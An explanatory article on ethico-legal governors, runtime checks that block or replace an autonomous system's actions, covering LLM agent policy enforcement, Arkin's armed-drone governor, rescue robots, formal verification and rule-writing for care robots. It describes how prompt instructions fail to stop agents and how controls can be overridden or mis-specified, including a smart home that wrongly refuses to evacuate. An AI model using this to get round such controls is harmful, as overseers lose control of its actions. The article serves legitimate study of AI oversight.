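# Ethico-Legal Governors for Autonomous Systems: Holding Machine Action to Legal and Moral Rules at Run Time

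## What an ethico-legal governor is

An ethico-legal governor is a component of an autonomous system, such as a robot, a vehicle or a piece of software, that checks what the system is about to do against written legal and ethical rules and can block or change the action before it happens. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) gives a software example. A company's agent, which runs on a large language model, tries to export a dataset of regulated personal data. A program between the agent and its tools intercepts the call and reduces it to the actor, the action and its target. A separate reasoning engine compares these facts with the company's policy. One rule forbids exporting regulated datasets, another permits it for agents that hold a credential from a named compliance authority, and a third ranks the permission above the ban.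 This agent has no such credential, so the engine returns a prohibition, the export does not run, and the agent receives a message that it has violated the policy.

The language model plays no part in the decision, so a user who persuades it to attempt the export still does not get the data. AgenticRei, the system in the example, is a prototype. It matches the names of credential issuers instead of verifying their signatures, and it is not yet connected to the agent software that companies run in production.

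### The name

The word "governor" comes from mechanical engineering. In 1788 James Watt fitted his steam engine with a pair of weights on a spindle turned by the engine. As the engine sped up, the weights swung outward and moved a set of levers that cut the flow of steam, which kept the speed within limits. In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at Georgia Tech borrowed the term for part of an armed robot's control system. It was meant to keep the robot within the laws of war and the rules of engagement by suppressing any lethal action that broke them. The analogy is loose in one respect, because a steam governor can correct a small error in speed over the engine's next few turns, while Arkin's governor has to check a shot before the robot fires it.

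Published accounts disagree about who built the first ethico-legal governor. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that Arkin's group is generally credited with the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, instead names Bringsjord and colleagues, who implemented rule-based governors in formal logic in 2006. The disagreement is partly about classification, since Nallur puts Arkin's work under a separate heading, constraint satisfaction. Bringsjord's group found that reasoning was slow, which faster computers can fix. A problem that more speed does not solve is that even simple contradictions among rules and situations made it hard to guarantee how the machine would behave.

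Arkin's group later adapted the design for health care, with a governor that monitors how a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver treat each other. In an interview with Robohub, Arkin called it an "intervening" ethical governor and said the architecture was meant to generalise beyond weapons.

The legal half of the name appears in *Reasonable Machines*, a manifesto by a computer scientist and a legal scholar in Berlin (Benzmüller and Lomfeld, 2020). It proposes "ethico-legal governors" as a layer of symbolic logic around an opaque AI system. Regulators would define the rules, and the governor would search for reasons that justify an intended action under them, much as slow, deliberate thinking in people checks fast intuition. The manifesto divides the work into seven modules and reports no working governor. *Value-Oriented Ethico-Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy* (Benzmüller and Fuenmayor,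 2021) states explicitly that the governor assesses and justifies critical actions before the machine is allowed to carry them out.

### Propose, assess, act

In all these designs, a planner (a program that searches for actions leading to a goal) or a learned model proposes an action. Software then has to describe the proposal in the terms the norms use. For example, if the proposal is a function call that takes a file number, a rule about personal data can't be applied to it until the file's contents are known. A separate reasoner works out which norms apply to the facts and which prevails if they conflict. Its verdict goes to a mechanism that controls whether the action runs.

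A governor can permit, refuse or replace an action, and a useful one attaches a reason to its verdict. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that a bare yes or no is not enough and lists other outputs: change the action's arguments, narrow what the agent can do, pass the case to a human, or wait for a condition to hold. It also lists rolling back an effect, but that is a repair made after the governor has done its work. For robots, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) adds that permission may come with conditions and that monitoring may continue while the action runs. A builder can test the reasoner before any machine depends on it. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), which introduced the LogiKEy framework for formalising norms, recommends offline tests of whether the governor answers example queries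 correctly and fast enough.

A care robot provides a clear example of replacement. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone et al., 2026) gives nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients through rehabilitation. The robot shares a patient's medical data on request unless the patient has not consented or the person asking has no authority to see the data. In either case, it withholds the data and explains why.

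Their software departs from the common scheme. It monitors the situation, works out what the rules require, and sends the robot tasks that override its plans, rather than vetting each of the robot's proposals. It can therefore require actions the robot never proposed, such as calling a nurse, but it does not stop a bad plan that triggers no rule.

The software chose the required action in all 750 simulated situations. This is good evidence that it follows its rules, but the simulations didn't test whether the rules are right. The researchers interviewed four academic experts about that question. They tried only one rule, about exercise sessions, on the physical robot.

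### Training, safety monitors and audits

A builder could also try to make the machine behave well in the first place. Nallur discusses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The designer does not have to commit to an ethical theory, though somebody still has to write a reward that captures ethical conduct. The learned behaviour may extend to situations that nobody wrote a rule for. But the norms are not written down, so nobody can point to the one the agent followed or amend it as soon as a statute changes.

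Instructions in a language model's prompt can influence its actions but can't block them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent instructed never to send emails without approval. The instruction makes an unapproved email less likely, but nothing stops the email if the agent proposes it. Only a check that every action must pass, such as a governor, gives a guarantee that an outsider can verify. However, a governor's designer has to choose its rules in advance, and, as Nallur points out, it handles situations the designer did not foresee badly. Most builders will also want to train the agent well, since a governor would have to refuse many of a badly behaved agent's actions.

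A physical safety monitor also blocks actions at run time, but it tests measurable quantities such as speed, force and the distance to the nearest person. These tests are quick and fairly simple, but they miss any wrong that doesn't affect those quantities, such as a robot reading a patient's medical record aloud to a stranger. A governor can cover that case, but it is more complex than the monitor because it needs facts about consent and authority that range sensors can't supply.

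An ethico-legal governor also makes a poor emergency stop. Under the care robot's exercise rule, the robot alerts a nurse to a patient's physical problems only if the patient has done fewer repetitions than expected and has already had some encouragement. Read literally, the rule means that a patient who finishes every repetition in pain gets a minute's rest and then the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues accept that the robot's ordinary control software, rather than its ethical rules, should handle severe physical problems.

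An audit comes after the action, and Benzmüller and Fuenmayor object that after-the-fact transparency and explanation are "hardly suited to prevent disasters in the first place". That seems right for irreversible harm, but an auditor can take weeks, hear witnesses, and see how things turned out. A governor has very little time and only the information its sensors and databases hold at that moment. AgenticRei responded in under 10 milliseconds in preliminary measurements, and the care robot's enforcement software took 76 milliseconds on average. A governor can still make the later audit easier. For each decision, AgenticRei stores the rule that matched and a digital fingerprint of the policy then in force, so an investigator can establish which rules applied at the time.

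### The kinds of norm

A norm is a rule about what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, usually under some condition. For example, drivers have an obligation to stop at a red light. A prohibition, such as the ban on smoking in a hospital ward, amounts to an obligation not to do something.

Permission is less simple because the word has two senses. A rule may expressly permit an action, as when a shop tells customers they can return an unworn coat within thirty days. People also call an action permitted when no rule forbids it. A builder therefore has to decide how the governor should treat actions that no rule covers. AgenticRei's engine denies whatever the policy does not expressly permit. That is sensible for an agent with access to company data, but it might keep a household robot idle for much of the day.

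A constitutive norm is a rule that one thing counts as another, and it forbids and requires nothing by itself. For example, if a city's traffic code counts electric scooters as vehicles, every rule about vehicles applies to them. Joshi and colleagues use constitutive norms for medical files. A child's cancer record counts as a health record, and a health record counts as protected health information, so a single ban on reading protected health information covers the child's record. The ban also covers types of record added later, once someone specifies what they count as. Without constitutive norms, policy writers would have to list every type by hand.

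Finally, most everyday rules are defeasible, meaning they hold by default but give way to an exception or a stronger rule. For example, visitors must leave the ward at eight unless the patient is dying. Under a defeasible rule, unlike in ordinary deductive logic, a new fact can remove a conclusion that already followed, and another duty may take its place. When a patient asks for food between meals, the care robot explains why eating has to wait. If it learns that the patient's glucose is low, it gives an approved snack and informs the nurse.

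### Pluralistic and expressive

Benzmüller and Lomfeld want the reasoning inside a governor to be "pluralistic" and "expressive". Both are technical requirements that come from the nature of law and morality.

A pluralistic governor can hold several value systems, or several logics, without assuming that one of them is correct. This is needed because the sources of norms disagree. In another example from Joshi and colleagues, an organisation forbids the export of any dataset, a project lets its members export a particular one, and a regulatory override allows export in response to a subpoena. Each rule comes from a different authority acting within its remit. A governor that stored the rules without recording who issued each one would have no principled way to choose between them.

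Moral theories disagree as well. Benzmüller and Lomfeld want to accommodate theories that judge an act by duties, by its consequences and by the agent's virtues. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) objects to earlier systems that used predefined rules to arrive at a single ethical theory, because people's values differ and change over time. People can also accept the same rule but disagree about why it holds. When De Sanctis and colleagues showed experts the rule about medical data, two read the refusal to share without consent as protecting the patient's autonomy, and a third read it as a plain legal requirement. The robot acts the same way under either reading, but if the rule later conflicts with another, its priority may well depend on which reading is right.

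Pluralism about logics is a different matter, though the two are easily confused. Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026) defend it in *Many Logics, One Methodology*. They argue that the logic should be a negotiable part of the design, which an engineer can inspect and exchange, because any fixed logic carries assumptions that its users stop noticing. Their main examples come from metaphysics, and they concede that a single well-understood logic may be the better engineering choice in many industrial settings. That might be true of a governor for a warehouse robot, but probably not of one that has to represent the reasoning of several legal traditions.

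An expressive logic can state conditions, exceptions, quantifiers (words like "every" and "some"), time, belief and obligation together. For example, a rule might say that every clinic that discloses a record believing the patient consented must tell the patient within three days of learning otherwise, unless a court has ordered silence. Without belief, the rule would also apply to a clinic that knew there was no consent. Without time, it would have no deadline, and without the exception, the governor would require a clinic under such a court order to commit contempt of court.

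Common policy engines fall well short of this. Joshi and colleagues note that Rego and Cedar, two languages in which companies write access rules, have no construct for an obligation. They can permit an agent to install software, but the accompanying duty to notify the head of information security needs a separate rule that must be connected by hand. More expressive logics usually require more computation, so a builder cannot simply choose the most expressive one.

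The early decisions in building a governor therefore constrain the later ones. The builder first chooses where in the machine the governor sits and what it may do there, then how to turn statutes and principles into rules a machine can check, and then which logic can express those rules. The builder also has to deal with conflicts, first among the norms of one code and later between moral and legal traditions that share no authority. A governed agent that learns may find ways around the norms, and one that runs on a language model acts through text and tool calls whose meaning the governor has to work out. It remains open whether a governor should be used at all, and how far the tests to date support using one.

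## Where to place the governor and what it may do

A governor can filter commands just before they reach a machine's motors, run beside the controller and test the controller's options in simulation, or sit inside the agent and choose among whole plans. Its position affects what it can do besides blocking commands. A filter before the motors receives one finished command, so it can stop a bad one but has little information for constructing a better one. A governor inside the agent can compare alternatives, but it is harder to add to a machine that somebody else built.

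### A filter before the actuators

Arkin's governor for armed robots is a filter between the behavioural controller, which issues commands, and the actuators, which steer the vehicle and release its weapons. It examines only lethal commands. In an interview with Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Arkin described it as a component that bolts on to the end of an existing system.

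The governor stores its norms as records called constraints. Each record shows whether the norm is a prohibition or an obligation, whether it comes from the laws of war or the mission's rules of engagement, and whether it is currently active. The record also contains an English description for the operator and a logical condition for the machine. For example, the condition for the ban on attacking cultural property is that the robot has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

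When the controller issues a command to fire, the governor first turns sensor readings and mission data into evidence, which consists of simple statements such as "the target is within the kill zone" (the area in which the mission's orders allow attacks). It then tests the active prohibitions against these statements. If the condition of any prohibition is true, the governor suppresses the strike. Otherwise, it checks the obligations and allows the strike only if at least one of them calls for force.

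In the last step, the software weighs the harm. It starts with the weapon most effective against the target and works through the positions from which the aircraft could release it. It discards any position that would violate a prohibition and, of the rest, keeps the one with the lowest estimate of casualties and structural damage. A human rates the target's military necessity from 1 to 5, and a table gives the collateral damage that each rating can justify: none at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. If the estimate exceeds that limit, the software tries the next weapon, and if no weapon passes, it suppresses the strike.

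Arkin's group invented the values in the table for the demonstration, but the table's structure still shows how much depends on the person who assigns the number. At level 5, the table rules out nothing, and only the prohibitions still protect anyone near the target.

The group demonstrated the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft armed with missiles and 500-pound bombs. They set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that only the governor would restrain it. In one scenario, enemy soldiers gather for a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applies. The governor suppresses the strike and reports the reason to the planning system.

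In the other scenario, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north, and a stationary taxi to the south. No rule forbids the attack outright, and one rule requires the aircraft to engage enemy convoys. The software rejects release positions that would damage either building. It finds one that spares both and allows the strike, although the bomb may still kill the people in the taxi.

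The bomb was assumed to be 90% effective against a small convoy and could injure non-combatants within 2,000 feet. The missile's figures were 20% and 20 feet. The software checks weapons in order and stops at the first one with an acceptable result, so it never worked out whether a missile would have spared the taxi. It minimises casualties only for the weapon it has chosen, not across all the weapons on board.

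These scenarios show the logic does what its designers intended, but they give no error rate. They also assume the robot can tell soldiers from civilians accurately. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* points out that the case studies supplied the relevant information up front. If a farmer's truck is misidentified as military in the camera image, every later step can work correctly and still approve the strike. The design requires the robot's certainty about a target to exceed a threshold set before the mission, but this helps only if the certainty figures are reliable.

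Arkin told Weng that his group built the system as a proof of concept and did not intend it for use in the field. He would restrict such robots to narrow situations in wars between states, such as clearing a building, and keep them out of counter-insurgency. Many people object to autonomous weapons no matter how good their governors are.

### Simulating consequences before acting

A filter of this kind responds only to what the robot is about to do, so it can't help when that action is harmless but somebody nearby is about to get hurt. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a governor for such cases, called a consequence engine. It runs in parallel with the robot's controller and simulates each action the robot could take next, along with the likely movements of everyone nearby. It then scores the outcomes and passes the scores to the part of the controller that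 selects actions.

The worked example has a robot and a person walking towards a hole in the ground. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

Under the governing rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the person, who then doesn't reach the hole. A safety monitor that forbade contact with people would have blocked the rescue.

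Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on small wheeled robots in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres, with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Other robots stood in for people. They couldn't sense the hole, but they steered around obstacles, so the governed robot could turn them away by getting in front of them. When alone, the governed robot avoided the hole every time. When one stand-in headed for the hole, the governed robot rescued it in every run.

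The researchers then sent two stand-ins towards the hole from equal distances. The robot saved at least one of them in about 58% of 33 runs, and both in 9%.

The engine had no basis for choosing between the two stand-ins, and it started afresh every half second, so earlier choices did not bind later ones. In one run the robot tried to reach both and missed both. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*, describes a failed run as showing "really great dithering". The successes were mostly due to noise. Because of small differences in starting position and timing, the engine sometimes detected danger to one stand-in before the other, and the robot went to that one.

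Winfield and colleagues could easily have added a tie-breaking rule, but chose not to because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a good reason for engineers not to decide alone whether a child comes before an adult, but a weaker reason for having no rule at all. It's hard to think of an ethical theory that prefers saving neither stand-in, and a coin toss at the start of each run would probably have saved one most of the time without favouring either.

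The set-up was also easier for the robot than a street would be. An external motion-tracking system supplied everyone's position, and a laptop ran the simulations. The engine assumed that the others would keep moving in a straight line at their current speed. This worked because the stand-ins moved almost that way and the engine corrected itself twice a second.

Physical simulation also covers only some kinds of harm. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* notes that simulation cannot help detect a risk to someone's autonomy and would probably miss privacy risks within a family or among health workers. A later version of the engine, for humanoid robots, was limited in a different way because it evaluated a small set of options that the ordinary controller had generated. The controller's selection of options therefore already determined part of the ethical choice.

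### Choosing among plans inside the agent

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) moved the governor into the agent in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*. A precursor to that article, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describes the mechanism for an unmanned civilian aircraft. The agent's program contains beliefs (statements about the world that it currently treats as true, perhaps wrongly), goals, and plans written by a programmer.

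This governor is not used in normal flight, because the designers assume that the standard plans are ethical and have been checked against the Rules of the Air. It is used when a plan has failed or no plan applies. The agent then requests alternative routes from a separate route planner. The planner labels each route with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the agent compares the labels using a ranking of those concerns.

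The comparison starts with the most serious concern each plan violates, and the plan whose concern is less serious wins. If the two concerns are equally serious, the plan with fewer violations at that level wins. If those counts are also equal, the comparison moves down to the next level.

In one of the three test scenarios, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway. A manned aircraft is crossing ahead, an airport worker has strayed onto the right-hand side, and there are runway lights on both sides. The concerns, from least to most serious, are damage to the aircraft (1), a collision with airport equipment (2), a collision with people (3), and a collision with a manned aircraft (4). Going straight risks a level 4 violation. Turning right risks levels 1 and 3, and turning left risks levels 1 and 2, so the aircraft turns left.

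In another scenario, the aircraft is short of fuel and can't find a safe landing site. Landing in a field with people in it risks a level 5 violation, which rules it out. Landing in a field under power lines or on an empty public road risks damage to critical infrastructure, a level 4 violation. The field under power lines also carries a level 3 risk of hitting objects on the ground, so the aircraft lands on the road.

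This ranking is easy to inspect, and it always produces a choice if at least one plan is available. However, it ignores how serious or likely each violation is, so one person at the far edge of a large field counts the same as a crowd in the middle. It also treats a single violation at a higher level as worse than any amount of damage at a lower one, so it would choose a plan that is certain to wreck a power station over one with a tiny chance of hitting a pedestrian. The first simplification looks easier to fix because the planner could attach estimates to its labels, whereas the strict ordering of levels is part of the method.

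Arkin's governor treats a prohibition as absolute and stops any strike that would violate it, whereas the aircraft's agent may violate any of its concerns if the alternatives are worse. Absolute bans are workable for a weapon because it can nearly always hold fire, but an aircraft in trouble may have no option that satisfies every concern.

### What model checking proves

A governor's designer also wants to know that it will follow its rules in cases nobody tried. One way to find out is model checking, in which software explores every possible execution of a program, or of a simplified model of it, and tests whether a stated property holds in all of them.

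Dennis and colleagues applied it to their third scenario, in which an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, so the agent turns right, but the intruder stays on a collision course. The planner then offers a left turn, a return to base, and an emergency landing. A left turn breaks only the turn-right rule, so the agent tries that next. When the intruder matches the turn, the agent heads back to base.

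In the checker, the intruder could appear or vanish at any point, so the plans could fail or succeed in every possible order. Dennis and colleagues proved that whenever the agent chose a plan that violated a concern, every other untried plan violated a concern at least as serious. Each proof took between 21 and 25 seconds and covered 54 states of the program. They say that how well the method scales remains an open question.

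The proofs apply to the code that would run in flight, which makes them stronger than proofs about a simplified model. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains that the checker examines the agent's program code before operation, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

The proofs guarantee less about the world outside the program. The 2016 article claims only that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner labels a field as empty when a family is picnicking there, the agent can land in the field and the proof still holds. Fisher (2015) made the same point more generally in a talk on verifying autonomous systems. Verifying the agent covers what the system tries to do and why, but not what it actually does. The aircraft's planner was also a stand-in, with routes written by hand for each scenario. And since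 the proofs take the ranking as given, they can't show that it is a good one.

The rescue robot shows the gap between a proof about decisions and a proof about outcomes. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine so that they could model-check it. The checker needs a finite number of states, so they replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid. Two simulated people each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step.

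Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reached its own goal. They couldn't prove that nobody fell into the hole, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person in danger. They did prove that whenever the robot registered a person in danger and had a safe path to them, that person did not fall. But this result depended partly on the layout, because whenever both people were in danger at once, the hole blocked the robot's path to one of them, so it never had to choose. The proof therefore doesn't cover the dilemma that the physical robots had failed to resolve.

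Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, say a builder should separately check that the software applies its ethical theory correctly and that the theory and the rules give the right answer in concrete situations. A proof of the first kind was done for a robot that used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a test code. It showed that the robot broke the third law, on protecting itself, only when every alternative broke the first or second. The same sort of proof would be possible for a terrible set of laws, so it does not show that the laws give the right answers.

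### What may follow a refusal

When a governor refuses an action, the machine may do nothing, look for another plan, carry out a substitute, or call a human. Arkin's governor allows all four. It cancels a forbidden strike, and the aircraft resumes its mission. It also reports which constraint caused the refusal to the planning system so that it can replan. It can replace a strike with a less harmful one by searching over weapons and release positions. It notifies the operator, and if a target has surrendered or is wounded, it asks friendly forces to take a prisoner.

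Replanning works if there is time and the planner uses the reason for the refusal. A planner that receives only a refusal may propose the same plan again. The aircraft's agent avoids a similar loop after a failure by removing from its list any plan it has already tried for the current goal.

To substitute an action, the governor needs both rules and information about what else the machine can do and what would happen if it did. The consequence engine gets this information from its simulator, which duplicates much of what the controller already contains. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* reports that researchers in Bristol were working on an ethical layer that could request new options when the controller's were not ethical enough. Such a governor would have to share responsibility for planning with the controller.

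Calling a human makes sense when the governor lacks a fact that only a human can supply. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* gives the example of a home-support robot whose owner smokes. People may smoke in their own homes, but they should understand the risks. The robot might check that the owner knows the risks and, if so, not interfere again.

On the runway there is no time to ask the operator, and even when there is time, the machine has to do something while it waits. The rule "ask the operator" is therefore incomplete unless the builder also specifies what the machine does without an answer. Builders usually leave this unspecified, so the machine does nothing by default.

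### When doing nothing is the wrong default

Inaction is a sensible default for a weapon, because somebody can usually authorise the strike later, but a bad one for a machine that is already moving or that people depend on. If the aircraft without brakes does nothing, it rolls into the manned aircraft, which is the worst of its options. All three routes risk violating some concern, so a governor made only of absolute bans would reject them all and cause that collision. In the example with the hole, standing still scores 10 for the person, the same as if the robot had driven in.

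Dennis and Fisher found a less obvious case while building an ethical reasoner for a smart home. The house could turn on its lights and tell people to evacuate. They gave it a scenario with a fire at night and expected it to do both, so that people could see their way out.

The reasoner used the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology and covers actions with both good and bad consequences. It requires that the agent intend some good and no harm, that the harm not be the means to the good, and that the good outweigh the harm. The designers assigned a value of −1 to having the lights on, because they use electricity, and +10 to the occupants' safety.

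The total was positive, but the reasoner also traced the causes. People could be safe only if they left, could leave only if they could see, and could see only if the lights were on. This made a consequence with a negative value the means to the good one. The principle forbids that however small the negative value is, so the reasoner ruled out the evacuation.

Every line of the model looks reasonable on its own. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that it isn't enough for the people affected to approve a governor's values and rules, since many would have missed the problem. Builders should also check particular outcomes, such as whether the house always evacuates when there is a fire. The designers at first couldn't agree on how to fix the model. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights themselves would then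 have no negative value, and the evacuation would pass.

That would fix the house example but not the problem of what the machine does by default. The reasoner did include "do neither" among its options, and on a strict reading this also fails the principle, because it aims at no good result. But when every option fails a test of permissibility, the machine still has to do something, and it usually defaults to inaction. A governor for a machine with people in its care therefore needs a way to rank options that all fail, as the aircraft has. It should also score inaction by the same standard as every other option, as the consequence engine does when it simulates standing still.

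### Overrides and changes to the rules

Someone must be able to change a governor's rules and override a rule that gives an absurd result. Arkin's design stores the laws of war in long-term memory, where changes require "two-key" permission. It stores the rules of engagement in short-term memory because each mission has its own. An operator can override a constraint using the same switch that makes it active or inactive.

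Every constraint has such a switch, including those that encode the laws of war. If one person can turn off the ban on attacking hospitals, requiring two people to delete it adds little protection. A builder could address this by treating overrides that stop a strike differently from those that release one. An operator should be able to stop a strike alone and at once, because stopping one by mistake does little harm. Releasing a strike that the governor has blocked should be at least as hard as changing the rule that blocked it.

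Designers must also decide whether the machine may change its own rules. Arkin told Weng that his group kept machine learning out of the military system for fear that a robot would start to generalise its targets in the field. The system can adapt only through a component modelled on guilt. If a strike does more damage than predicted, this component makes the robot less likely to release that weapon in similar circumstances, until eventually it engages no targets at all.

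A governor that adapts only toward more restraint suits a weapon, because restraint is the safe direction there. It would not suit the smart home, which would become more dangerous if each false alarm made it less likely to order an evacuation.

The aircraft's agent may choose its actions, but people set its concerns and their ranking in advance. The prototype uses one ranking at a time, for the current phase of flight. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping phases would cause problems. For example, if one phase ranks harm to animals above damage to the aircraft, and another ranks damage to property above damage to the aircraft, the agent has no basis for ranking harm to animals against damage to property.

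Some governors may have to follow the changing values of the people who use them. Dennis and Fisher suggest that the system could learn a user's priorities, write them down as explicit rules, and test itself again against standard scenarios. It would flag any preferences that went against standard ethics. They offer this as an idea for research, and somebody would still have to choose the scenarios.

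### Response time

The consequence engine shows that a governor that looks further ahead or decides more often can test fewer actions each time. Its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second of computing gave 300 seconds of simulated events. The researchers looked 10 seconds ahead for each action, which allowed about 30 actions per cycle. Looking 20 seconds ahead or deciding twice as often would have reduced that to about 15. A faster computer eases the trade-off, but a busier scene takes longer to simulate.

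Once the aircraft's governor receives a set of plans, it only compares short lists of labels. The planner does the slow work of finding routes and predicting what each might hit. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* proposes a general architecture with a similar division of work. Separate reasoners, each with its own methods, would gather evidence about matters such as safety and privacy, and a central arbiter would apply the rules to that evidence. Engineers could then do most of the work on speed in the reasoners and verify the arbiter separately.

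The proposal doesn't remove the delay, because the arbiter must still wait for evidence. If the privacy report arrives too late, the machine uses the builder's default for missing evidence. Like the treatment of inaction, that default needs as much care as the rules.

### A governor for patients and caregivers

Arkin's later governor had more time to reason because it watched conversations. Parkinson's disease can cause facial masking, which weakens a patient's control over the muscles of the face. The caregiver then misses smiles and other signals, and the relationship suffers. In *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease using Robot co-Mediators*, Arkin describes a five-year project to put a robot mediator in the room. Shim and Arkin (2015) write in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* that the governor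 is meant to protect the dignity of both people.

The governor's norms come from occupational therapy guides rather than the laws of war. One part of the software gathers evidence, such as a raised voice, and another applies rules to select a response. If the patient and caregiver start yelling at each other, or one starts to leave the room, the robot intervenes with words or a gesture. A companion component models the caregiver's empathy and the patient's shame and embarrassment, and gives subtler, non-verbal cues before the governor needs to intervene.

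Because this governor oversees people, it lacks the main power of the others, which is to block an action before it happens. It cannot intercept an insult the way software can stop a command to fire. The robot detects shouting only after it has begun, and then it can only try to persuade. By the strict definition it is closer to a mediator than a governor, although it gathers evidence, applies rules and responds in much the same way.

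Wording also matters when a governor relies on persuasion. To test it, the researchers filmed a humanoid robot intervening in simulated situations. Shim reports in *Intervening Ethical Governor* that they showed the videos to people aged 60 or over and interviewed them about whether the robot's responses were appropriate. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Robots could act as ethical mediators between patients and caregivers*, the team then planned to use less accusatory phrasing, along the lines of "let's calm down", and to add physiological measurements to help the robot recognise emotions.

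When Arkin spoke to Weng in February 2017, his group was running tests with people aged 50 or over and hoped to work with Parkinson's patients in the final year of the grant. Researchers can learn that a robot sounds rude by interviewing people about a video. To find out whether the robot helps patients and caregivers get along, they would have to leave it with pairs for some weeks and compare them with pairs who had no robot.

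## Turning laws and ethical principles into rules a machine can check

The governors described so far all start from rules already written in a form a program can test, but few norms come in that form. For example, a care home's duty to respect its residents' dignity specifies no trigger, deadline or sensor reading, so a governor can't apply it until someone works out what it requires of a particular machine.

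### From a principle to a rule

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, describe a five-stage method for turning norms into rules. They call these SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. Their example is a robot that helps people get dressed at home. It has cameras, a microphone, a touch screen and a link to a support team, and it can control the lights and curtains.

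In the first stage, users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers choose principles together. Townsend and colleagues suggest starting from seven duties listed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as fidelity, justice and not harming others, and adding principles from law, professional codes and local culture. They leave the list unranked because they think a principle's importance depends on the setting. For the dressing robot, the principles include doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and privacy.

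In the second stage, the group connects each principle to something the robot can detect or do. This usually requires a proxy, a concrete condition that stands in for the principle. For example, following the user's instructions is a proxy for respecting autonomy, and voice recognition helps the robot do this. Keeping an undressed user out of public view is a proxy for protecting privacy, which the robot can do by controlling the curtains. The choice of hardware can also create a problem, because a motion sensor that uses a camera threatens privacy more than one that uses infrared.

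The group can now draft a rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. In the third stage, they look for principles the draft might violate and notice that people outside could see an undressed user. In the fourth, they decide which principle matters more here. Townsend and colleagues choose privacy and add an exception that if the user is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why.

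The fifth stage tests the longer rule in the same way. Refusing to open the curtains could severely distress the user, which is itself a harm. So they add a second exception that overrides the first. If the user is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains even if the user is undressed.

That outcome is debatable. It exposes people when they may be least able to judge whether they mind, and users might learn to get their way by shouting. Another of Townsend and colleagues' rules has the robot close the curtains before dressing someone unless the home is on the third floor or above, which fails if there is a tall building across the street. Further exceptions could fix both rules, but each exception would need the same scrutiny. Townsend and colleagues would stop refining a rule when another round no longer makes anyone more confident in it. Their method shows which principle took priority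 over which, so that others can challenge the choice, but it can't show that the choice was right. They present the method as a proof of concept.

### What "unless" means

A program also needs an exact meaning for "unless". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), which uses the curtain rule as an example, notes that earlier formalisations followed the philosopher W. V. Quine and read the word as an inclusive "or". On that reading, "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" means that the robot opens the curtains, or the user is undressed, or both. The sentence is still true if the robot opens the curtains while the user is undressed. Only the words after "in which case" forbid this. If a rule-writer omits them because they seem obvious, the robot is free to open the curtains or leave them closed when the user is undressed.

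*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives SLEEC rules a precise logical form, so that standard solvers, which robot developers already have, can reason with them. Rule-writers don't need to learn the logic, because they can use a small language close to English. Each rule has a trigger and a response, often with a deadline, and can have any number of "unless" clauses. If an "unless" clause applies and has no response of its own, it switches the rule off. De Sanctis and colleagues point out that such rules specify how a system responds to particular conditions, not its overall goals.

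### Checking a finished rule set

Rules that seem sensible individually can conflict with each other. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that supports people with mild impairments at home. If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. If it finds the user on the floor, it must call within four minutes, but if the user does not assent, it must not call for four minutes. If both happen at once and the user does not assent, the robot cannot follow both rules.

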